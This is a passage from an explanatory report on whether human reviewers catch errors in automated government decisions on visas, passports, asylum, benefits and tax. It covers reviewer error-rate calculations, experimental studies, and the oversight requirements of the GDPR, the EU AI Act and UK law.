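The Australian test appears to demand the most from officials, but in Pintarich's case it helped the tax office and harmed a taxpayer who had trusted its letter. A British taxpayer with a similar letter could at least argue that HMRC had cancelled the interest, because section 103 gives HMRC's acts the same effect as an officer's. If the letter had instead demanded money by mistake, the Australian taxpayer would probably be better off. He could argue that the tax office had not decided anything because there had been no mental process, whereas a British taxpayer could not defeat the demand by showing that no officer had considered it.

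## What experiments show about reviewers catching machine errors

A law that requires officials to consider every case does not ensure that they notice when the software is wrong. Agency records rarely show whether officials catch these errors, because they record how often staff departed from a recommendation but not whether the staff or the software was right. In experiments, researchers usually know the right answers, so they can count both the errors that reviewers catch and the correct results that reviewers wrongly change.

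### Corrected errors and spoiled results

Whether a reviewer improves on the software depends on two rates. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer puts right. The spoiling rate, *s*, is the share of right outputs that the reviewer turns into wrong ones. If the software errs in a share *e* of cases, then

combined error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*.

Suppose software gets 10% of 10,000 applications wrong. A reviewer corrects 60% of the 1,000 errors, which leaves 400, and wrongly changes 5% of the 9,000 correct results, which adds 450. The total is 850 errors, or 8.5% of applications. The table shows what happens if the authority buys better software and keeps the same reviewer.

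| Software's error rate | Errors the reviewer misses | Right results the reviewer spoils | Combined error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 450 | 8.5% |
| 5% | 200 | 475 | 6.75% |
| 1% | 40 | 495 | 5.35% |

When a program's error rate is below *s*/(*c* + *s*), here 7.7%, the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct. In this formula, *c* is the share of the program's errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports that people working with AI rarely do better than the AI alone, and this may be one reason why.

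The formula counts all errors equally, which a government should not always do. Wrongly overturning a few correct approvals is more serious if it leads to deportation than if it leads to a second letter. The calculation also changes when officials review only flagged cases, where the software is wrong much more often. If 52% of flags are false, as with the IRS's identity-theft filters in 2024, the same reviewer would cut the error rate among those cases to about 23%.

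Researchers can't work out the correction rate or the spoiling rate from an override rate, like the one from American immigration detention, so without test results they have to assume both. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error checks in the American food assistance programme, illustrates how much can depend on the correction rate. In one arrangement, staff examined the cases that AI flagged and gave the rest an ordinary review. 24 jurisdictions reached their target when the simulation assumed that staff were worse at correcting flagged errors, and 27 did when it assumed they were better. Failed corrections did more damage than errors the AI failed to flag, because nobody looked at a flagged case again. Since the correction rates were assumed, the results don't show how well real staff perform.

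### Passport officers and lists of similar faces

When someone applies for an Australian passport, face recognition software searches the existing passport photographs and shows an officer the most similar ones. If one of them shows the applicant under another name, the application may be fraudulent. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) recreated this task with real passport photographs. Each participant saw 180 lists of eight faces and had 18 seconds for each list. Half of the lists included the applicant.

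| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Officers who check passport applications | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% and caught no fraud. The officers found some of the matches but also picked out many lookalikes. They checked about 60 such lists a day in their normal work, yet did no better than people who had never done this work. Officers with more years of service did not score higher. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

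The time limit was probably not the main problem. In an earlier experiment without one, 36 students took about ten seconds per list and got 45% right for adults and 39% for children. The officers' results also fit those in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), in which passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs.

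The 2015 percentages reflect the software used at the time, Cognitec's DBScan 4.1. In a benchmark with police photographs, it put the right face among its top eight results in about 90% of searches, and the researchers suggested halving such scores to account for the human review that follows. A newer program will miss fewer matches, but the officer's task may not get easier, because a program that searches millions of photographs can also fill the list with very close lookalikes.

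### Advice that fits what people already think

Face matching has a right answer, but officials who predict whether someone will overstay a visa or hide income have more room for their own views, and those views influence which advice they follow.

Selective adherence is the tendency to accept advice when it fits a stereotype and discount it when it does not. In Dutch experiments, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not trust the algorithm more than the expert, so they showed no sign of automation bias. But they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.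 A further experiment, with Dutch civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, did not find this pattern. The scandal may have made them more alert to discrimination, in which case the effect could return as memories fade.

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested how Dutch police officers used a mock system for predicting crime. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. This gives officers a chance to correct bad advice if their intuition is right, but it also means that good advice may not change a biased officer's mind.

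Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would stop software from discriminating (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). In February 2023 they asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to decide how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained prediction models on the results. That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people. Each professional's pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed.

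One group of 460 participants chose without software. Another 474 got advice from a "fair" model that ignored sex and nationality, and 477 got advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Participants could see how much each characteristic counted towards the recommendation. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

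The professionals did not follow either model closely, and they were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little more than chance. The advice still affected the outcome. Professionals without software had favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model turned it into a bias against women and also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

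EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, but participants were paid for choosing productive applicants, not for choosing fairly, and most would have earned more by following either model. An official whose job is to look for discrimination might do better. In follow-up interviews, however, participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own idea of fairness, which suggests that instructions from superiors would matter a great deal. The models were also small and simple, and the researchers did not test them on fresh data.

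Even experienced decision makers depart from advice more often for some people than for others. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that defendants' age, marital status, employment and race all helped predict when American judges departed from algorithmic sentencing advice.

### AI summaries of asylum interviews

The experiments so far concern scores and recommendations. The Home Office has begun to give asylum caseworkers AI-written text, which is harder to check than these. One tool summarises transcripts of applicants' interviews, which can exceed 50 pages, and another finds and summarises policy information about the applicant's country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes 2024 pilots of both tools.

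Caseworkers with the summary tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The estimate is based on details that staff recorded themselves for 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. The policy search tool saved 37 minutes per case.

Technical specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did and removed the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete. Only 26 users answered the survey, and 23% of them (about six people) were not fully confident in the remaining summaries, even though the specialists had already checked them.

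The Home Office found no effect on the quality of decisions in a sample examined by its quality reviewers. Since the specialists had removed the faulty summaries, the pilot did not test whether caseworkers would notice them. If a summary leaves out a threat that the applicant mentioned, a caseworker who conducted the interview may remember it, but one who inherited the file may not. In 10,000 cases, an error rate of 9% would produce 900 faulty summaries, and 450 would remain if caseworkers caught half. The department could have measured how often caseworkers notice faults by leaving known ones in test files that did not affect real applicants.

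Checking was also slower than necessary because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers left out these references to keep the pilot simple, and some caseworkers said this reduced the time they saved. Interviewees said the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence because people may not know what has influenced them.

The Home Office says that its AI search and summary tools cannot replace any part of the asylum decision process. But according to a legal opinion described by EIN, an immigration law information service, both tools create new text for the decision maker instead of just organising the sources. That description seems more useful for judging the risk, because a summary determines what a hurried reader sees first. In November 2025 the immigration minister told Parliament that all asylum caseworkers could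 use the search tool and that the full rollout of the summary tool would follow in the new year (Norris, 2025, *Asylum*). In March 2026, when an MP asked about the merits of AI in asylum cases, Norris again cited the time savings from the pilots (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

### Which safeguards improve detection

The most common remedy is to have the program explain its recommendations, but the results have been disappointing. Explanations had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. A plausible explanation can reassure reviewers even if it gives them nothing to check.

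Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks whether a company that has bought a debt has proved its case when the debtor does not respond to the lawsuit. It links each recommendation to highlighted passages in the original documents. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average legal requirement than those without it, and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest when the evidence was scattered through long files, where students using the assistant made up to 62% fewer errors.

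This is good evidence that such a tool can help, but it does not isolate the effect of the citations, because the other students had no AI advice. The paper also describes a suggestive earlier experiment with 206 law students. Highlighting the relevant parts of a legal complaint cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The asylum summary tool was closer to the summaries alone, although its users reported saving time.

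Automated assistants also have to be accurate to be useful. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a randomised trial in which accurate chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions.

The warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not make people follow the discriminatory model less often than the fair one. The experiment had no group that used the generic model without a warning, so the warning may still have had some effect. The warning was also very general, whereas a message such as "this address may be out of date" would give a reviewer something specific to verify.

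Managers can measure the correction rate directly by planting known errors, called seeded cases, among real work. White and colleagues proposed inserting known matches into passport officers' lists. A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate. If an officer catches 9 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 68%. If a team catches 90 of 200, the range narrows to 38–52%. Managers would also need to plant correct outputs that look suspicious, or they would reward staff for overriding everything.

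*Counting the Bandages* (2026) used seeded errors to study when AI reviewers choose to check drafts, so its results do not apply directly to people. The reviewers caught 32% of the wrong figures with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. The researchers told them that each lookup took three minutes and each missed error meant ten hours lost. Nine lookups took 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the drafts contained an error. When the stated error rate rose to around that level, the reviewers mostly switched from checking nothing to checking everything.

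An official may have less reason to check, because the applicant bears most of the harm from a missed error. If a missed error causes the official only an hour of extra work, the same full check is worthwhile for the official only when at least 45% of outputs are wrong. Telling staff the software's error rate would not change that threshold, but making the agency bear more of the consequences of its mistakes might.

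Adding a second reviewer can help, depending on how the reviewers' answers are combined. White and colleagues cite research in which people matched faces more accurately in groups. The table assumes two independent reviewers who each correct 60% of errors and wrongly change 5% of correct results. It shows the combined error rate under two rules, for software that is wrong in 10% of cases and for flags that are wrong in 52%.

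| Rule | 10% wrong | 52% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8.5% | 23% |
| Either of two reviewers can change the result | 10.4% | 13% |
| Both must agree to change it | 6.6% | 33% |

Requiring both reviewers to agree before clearing a person is safer when most outputs are right, but letting either reviewer clear the person is better when about half the flags are false. Both calculations assume that the reviewers judge independently, which they don't if the second sees the first one's answer or if the same score influences both.

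The strongest result with working officials is the facial examiners' lead of about 20 percentage points. They had more training than the other officers and spent more time comparing faces. But there were only seven of them, and people with a talent for the task may have been more likely to take the job. Practice alone evidently did not produce the lead. White and colleagues recommend testing staff on the task before choosing them, and cite evidence that feedback on right and wrong answers helps. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they normally got no such feedback.

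### From the laboratory to an office with quotas

Most of these experiments are easier for reviewers than office work would be. Half of the passport lists contained a match, whereas White and colleagues cite an estimate that one application in 400 is fraudulent. At that rate, an officer who checks 60 lists a day would see a fraudulent application about once every seven working days. People miss a larger share of mismatches when mismatches are rare, so the officers' detection rate may be lower at work than in the test.

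Heavy workloads probably make reviewers miss even more errors. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites experiments in which people missed more mismatches under time pressure and later in long sessions. Outside the laboratory, court attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each debt case, and the average file is 55 pages. Law students whom Worledge and colleagues trained to check such files took 14 minutes. The researchers also audited 188 cases the creditor had won. They found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused judgment, and that another 10% should have led to a smaller award. The attorneys were not reviewing software, but their time per case is close to that of British visa officers, who had under six minutes for a green application.

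Experiments can also understate what officials can do. A caseworker may know that a certain employer always issues payslips late, and may be able to telephone an applicant, while laboratory participants have only what is on the screen. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, which leaves a gap between research and practice. This criticism applies less to the passport study than to most, since its participants did their own job with real photographs. For visas, benefits and tax, the direction of the findings is more reliable than the percentages.

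### Green's objection to oversight requirements

Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Drawing on the experimental evidence, he argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make it easier to adopt faulty or controversial software. An agency can point to the official who reviews the decisions instead of showing that the software works. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that official, who may have had little power to prevent it.

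He proposes moving the burden from the official to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the planned form of human review works. The public, or a body accountable to it, would then have to approve the plan.

Some reviewers catch errors. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research on an American child welfare hotline, where staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when it displayed a wrong score. It also describes a trial at Georgia State University in which advisers used software to decide which students to help. About two thirds of their interventions plausibly drew on information the software did not have. *Man and machine* reports that some judges outperform algorithmic recommendations.

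These findings suggest that human review can work, which is consistent with Green's proposal. An agency with staff like those on the hotline could keep its reviewers by presenting the evidence. Agencies without such evidence would struggle to pass his test, including most of those that defend their software by saying that an official makes the decision.

A more practical objection is that testing every tool with planted errors takes staff and time, and a tool may change before the test is over. A public vote of approval does not guarantee quality either, since the Dutch parliament passed the strict childcare benefit law. The testing requirement therefore seems easier to defend than the approval requirement, at least for tools that can stop a payment or lead to detention.

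*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly criticises what it calls "fictional human oversight", which looks like control but no longer provides it. It suggests that organisations examine the quality of overrides, how often staff refer cases upwards, and whether reviewers could change outcomes. An agency could start collecting this information without a new law. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green's observation that overseers often have little time and many cases to review, so the agency would also need to record how long each review took.

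## What regulators, legislators and auditors now require of human review

Green would require agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that their reviewers catch errors. European law requires less. Its first test is whether a person took part in the decision at all, and only some of the newer rules cover what that person must know or be able to do.

### The word "solely" in Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them as significantly. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Tax and border authorities generally have to rely on a law,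 because taxpayers and travellers have no contract with them and little freedom to refuse consent. The GDPR's preamble includes monitoring fraud and tax evasion among the things a law may authorise.

Because of the word "solely", an authority also has the option of having an official confirm the result. The EU's data protection authorities warned in 2018 guidelines that a token gesture would not count. The official must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The last condition is hard to meet because many reviewers see little beyond the records that produced the flag.

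### When a score is itself the decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court papers as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her what her score was and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, rejected this defence. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects the person. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Because lenders drew so strongly on the score, the judges held that calculating it was already a decision under Article 22. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score properly because it would not be the decision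 maker, and the bank generally could not do so because it would not know how SCHUFA had reached it. The judges also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depended on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score could therefore be a decision at one authority and advice at another, depending on how officials use it. The table applies this test to four earlier cases, but for three of them the exercise is hypothetical, because the GDPR covered only the Dutch model, and only from May 2018.

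| Software output | What followed | Was the output decisive? |
|---|---|---|
| American recommendation to detain without bond | Detention without bond in 98% of cases | Almost certainly |
| Red rating in Croydon | Refusal in 51% of visit applications | Probably not |
| Hit on an EU air passenger in 2019 | Referral to another authority in 19% of cases | No |
| Selection of a new Dutch childcare claim | No payment until an official had finished the review | Probably, for the delay |

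In the Dutch case, an official decided on entitlement, but selection delayed the payment. A delay of a few days might not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but a delay of several months probably would be for a family on a low income.

A tax authority should not be able to avoid Article 22 just by doing the scoring itself. It could fairly object that SCHUFA involved two organisations, whereas an office that both calculates the score and makes the decision has all the information needed for an explanation, which leaves a smaller gap in protection. The planned travel authorisation system, ETIAS, is closer to SCHUFA because a central system will flag applicants and a national unit will decide.

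The ruling also makes acceptance rates legally important. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies. An authority that says its scores are only advisory would find that hard to prove without figures on how often officials depart from them.

In a less noticed part of the judgment, the CJEU held that national laws authorising automated decisions must give people at least the rights to human intervention, to express their view and to challenge the decision. Article 22 expressly guarantees these rights only for decisions based on a contract or consent. The ruling supports the Finnish deputy ombudsman's worry about letting software decide taxpayers' objections.

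### What an explanation must contain

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her credit as insufficient. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports the Court of Justice's ruling that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that would not be a concise and intelligible explanation. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

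Suppose a visa authority adds 30 points for no travel to Europe in the past five years, 25 for being under 25 and 20 for a temporary job, and refuses, without further review, anyone who scores 60 or more. An applicant with all three features scores 75. A useful explanation would be that a recent trip to Europe would have lowered her score to 45. If she made such a trip on a passport that has since expired, she would then know to send that passport. She could also work this out from a list of the three weights, but a learned model may have hundreds.

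Authorities worry that applicants will use such explanations to get around the rules. The risk depends on how easily an applicant can fake the fact in question. Officials can check a claim about past travel against passport stamps or border records, but a claim about a permanent job may rest on an employer's letter, which is easier to forge.

Under the ruling, a company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs secrecy against the person's right of access. A country may not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule. The GDPR lets countries restrict people's rights by law to protect taxation or public security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The Austrian case did not settle whether a tax authority may keep all its risk rules secret on that basis, as German law seems to allow. Letting a judge see the secret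 material would often be a workable compromise, and the Court of Justice has already required this for air passenger screening.

The ruling's main limit is that it covers only automated decisions. If an official meaningfully reviews the score and then refuses the visa, the applicant may have no right under the ruling to learn how the score was calculated.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the suppliers and users of "high-risk" systems, whether or not a person makes the final decision.

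Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret their output correctly, and disregard, override or stop them. Article 26 requires the authority using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A supplier could satisfy much of Article 14 with a clear screen and a good manual. Whether reviewers catch errors depends more on what the authority does under Article 26, which sets no minimum time for reviewing a case.

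The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include assessing whether someone who wants to enter or has entered the EU poses a security, health or irregular migration risk, and helping officials to examine asylum, visa and residence applications. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, give the example of a system that ranks visa applicants by their predicted risk of overstaying and sends particular groups for intensive checks. This system closely resembles the Dutch foreign ministry's scoring.

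According to the draft, a supplier cannot make a system low-risk just by requiring a person to take part. The exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks does not cover systems that profile people. The draft also addresses a way around the Act, in which AI produces overstay rates by route and season and an ordinary rule-based program uses them to flag named travellers. The two count together as one high-risk system, although neither would be high-risk on its own.

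Adding a meaningful review takes an authority's decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not change the authority's duties under the AI Act. This is the biggest difference between the two laws. The AI Act's approach seems sounder for border tools, because confirmation bias can occur even in a meaningful review.

### Two reviewers for a face match

The AI Act requires more than one reviewer for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which picks someone out of a database, for instance from camera images. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not cover an ordinary passport gate, which only checks that a traveller matches their own document.

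A second reviewer could prevent most wrongly confirmed matches. The Australian passport officers in the 2014 experiment accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. At that rate, one officer would wrongly confirm 140 of 1,000 false matches, while two officers working independently would both confirm only about 20. Two officers would also miss more true matches, since either officer could reject a match.

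However, EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The exception covers the public authorities most likely to use such systems, and a wrong match in these areas can lead to detention. There may be a good reason for the exception at a border post with one officer on a night shift, but that officer could often send the images to a colleague elsewhere.

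### Tax authorities and the later deadlines

Annex III does not list ordinary tax administration. The European Commission explains in its draft that the law enforcement heading does not cover administrative work by tax and customs authorities, such as non-punitive compliance checks. A system that helps customs officers decide which goods to inspect is therefore not high-risk under that heading, but one that profiles suspects in a criminal smuggling investigation would be.

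Annex III lists systems that assess whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, so the Dutch childcare model would probably have counted as high-risk, even though a branch of the tax authority ran it. If the same authority had used the same method to choose income tax returns for checks, the human oversight duties would not have applied. This distinction is hard to justify by the harm to the person, since a wrong tax demand can be as large as a wrong benefit debt.

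The Act also covers only AI systems. HMRC's travel match was a fixed rule, so the Act would not have covered it even if the United Kingdom had still been in the EU.

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The table combines the regulation's dates with those in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

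| System | Date |
|---|---|
| New high-risk systems in the Annex III areas | 2 December 2027 |
| Public authorities' high-risk systems already in use by then | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
| AI components of the EU's large migration and border databases, if in use before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

An authority that uses a visa risk model today could therefore have until August 2030 to meet the oversight rules. If the launch of ETIAS, one of the EU's large databases, slips past August 2027, any AI components that first come into use after that date would lose the extra time.

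The 2026 regulation made other changes that affect reviewers. Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must still take measures to support this. Organisations that use AI systems may now process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict conditions. The European Union gave risk scores for public permits as an example of why this was needed. Equality bodies can also obtain a system's documentation through the national AI supervisor. With these last two changes, organisations and equality bodies could find unfair patterns that no reviewer can see in a single file.

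### A right of challenge in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after Brexit, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. An organisation may now generally automate a significant decision if it tells the person, lets them comment on and contest the result, and provides human intervention when they ask for it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. The data protection regulator, the ICO, describes the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

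The change matters most when a review turns out to be a formality. In the EU, the decision would then be unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied, whereas in the United Kingdom it could be lawful if the authority had offered the safeguards. The UK approach has the advantage of giving authorities less reason to pretend that their officials decide everything. But it relies more on the people affected to challenge decisions, and few do. Among the claims that the Dutch risk model selected, objections amounted to only about 6% of the decisions to cut or stop a benefit.

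The stricter limits on sensitive data could apply to the Home Office's immigration tool IPIC, because it processes information about health. The Home Office would need a specific legal ground for any significant decision that relied on that information if officials accepted the tool's recommendation without meaningful involvement. The department says a person reviews every recommendation that affects a migrant.

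The Act does not specify what makes involvement meaningful, and it lets ministers declare by regulation that it exists in particular kinds of case. Most of the detail therefore comes from the regulator, the ICO, whose *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is draft guidance published for consultation on 31 March. The law firm Wiggin reports that the ICO wants to interpret "decision" broadly. That could cover some scores, much as the SCHUFA ruling did in the EU. British courts can take that ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

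According to a legal commentary on recruitment published on Chambers, the reviewer must have the authority to change the outcome and be able to influence it before it takes effect. A right to complain after HMRC has stopped a payment would therefore not make the original decision a human one. HMRC's staff had the power not to suspend Child Benefit, but they lacked the payroll records. The 2025 suspensions came too early for the new Act to apply, but the Act covers the scheme that HMRC restarted in March 2026. In a draft impact assessment, the regulator (ICO, 2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

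The EU has considered a similar change. The Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital laws, and EDRi (2026) objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' first compromise draft seemed to drop the idea, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this. Member states have since agreed their negotiating position, and talks will start once the European Parliament has its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

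### Guidance on the reviewer's working conditions

The laws say little about the conditions in which reviewers work. The Dutch data protection authority tried to fill this gap in 2025 with practical guidance on meaningful human intervention. The guidance contains questions for organisations about their staff, the design of the technology, the work process and how managers supervise it. The authority warns that time pressure or a confusing screen can make a review merely symbolic, even if the reviewer has full power to change the result.

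The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2026 checklist is more specific. It proposes a maximum workload and a record of every override, which would give an inspector figures to check. Neither document specifies how many minutes a case needs. A single figure would make little sense, because confirming a date of birth takes seconds and reading six months of bank statements may take half an hour. An authority could still time experienced staff on a sample of each kind of case and base its targets on the results.

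### What auditors found when they looked

Data protection authorities often begin with a complaint, while auditors can review a government's systems one by one. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Three of the nine met all of the court's basic requirements, which covered matters such as responsibility, data quality, privacy and security.

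Its later survey, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), was broader but less thorough, because it relied on what organisations reported about themselves. Seventy organisations listed 433 AI systems. They had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems they were using, and only 5% of the systems appeared in the public algorithm register. Some of the missing systems were probably harmless office tools, but without a risk assessment it is hard to know which ones need a human reviewer.

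The Australian National Audit Office reached a similar conclusion in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), judging the tax office's arrangements only partly effective. The tax office had 43 AI models in use in May 2024 and had not completed its own data ethics assessments for 74% of them. For those models, it had skipped a step at which it could have asked what the officials using them needed to know, though this does not show that the models or the officials made mistakes.

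In the United Kingdom, departments are supposed to publish a record of each significant algorithm they use in dealing with the public. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained in March 2025 that only 33 records had been published by that January. More records would help people find out that a tool exists, but they would be a poor guide to the quality of human review. This is because the standard form covers how officials use a tool's output but not how often they reject it.

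Auditors can also count wrong decisions, as the National Audit Office did when it worked out how many eligible people had lost their Child Benefit payments. Checking for missing assessments is quicker and covers more systems, but an authority can complete every form and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

### The tests and their gaps

Regulators, legislators and courts use broadly similar tests for reviewers, although no single law contains them all.

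| Test | Where it appears | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 2018 GDPR guidelines, AI Act, British regulator's approach | Whether managers discourage changes |
| Information | 2018 GDPR guidelines, AI Act | Which records the reviewer must be able to open |
| Competence | 2018 GDPR guidelines, AI Act | Whether reviewers catch errors when someone tests them |
| Time | Dutch guidance, European checklist | How long each kind of case needs |
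| Records | AI Act, Court of Justice ruling on air passengers | Why a reviewer agreed with the software |
| Monitoring of overrides | European checklist | Whether the overrides were right |

The tests with the most legal force are the easiest for an authority to meet on paper. It can write a reviewer's powers into a job description and keep a training certificate on file. Giving reviewers enough time and monitoring their overrides costs more, and these tests appear mainly in guidance. The AI Act requires authorities to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but a log may show only that an official pressed "confirm".

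Regulators also disagree about when one reviewer is enough. The European checklist recommends two reviewers for any decision with serious effects, while the AI Act requires two only for biometric matches and allows exceptions at the border. Canada's directive bases the safeguards on a system's impact level, which the department itself determines.

The largest gap is in the coverage of simple software in tax offices. If a fixed rule flags a taxpayer and an official confirms the tax demand in two minutes, the AI Act does not apply, because the rule is not AI and the work is ordinary tax administration. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if the official's involvement was not meaningful, and the tax office holds nearly all the evidence about that.

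The outcome of a case may therefore depend on who has to produce this evidence. The GDPR requires the authority to produce it. The Dutch regulator applied that rule to the tax authority in 2026, but the court in the VAT case expected the taxpayer to supply the facts.
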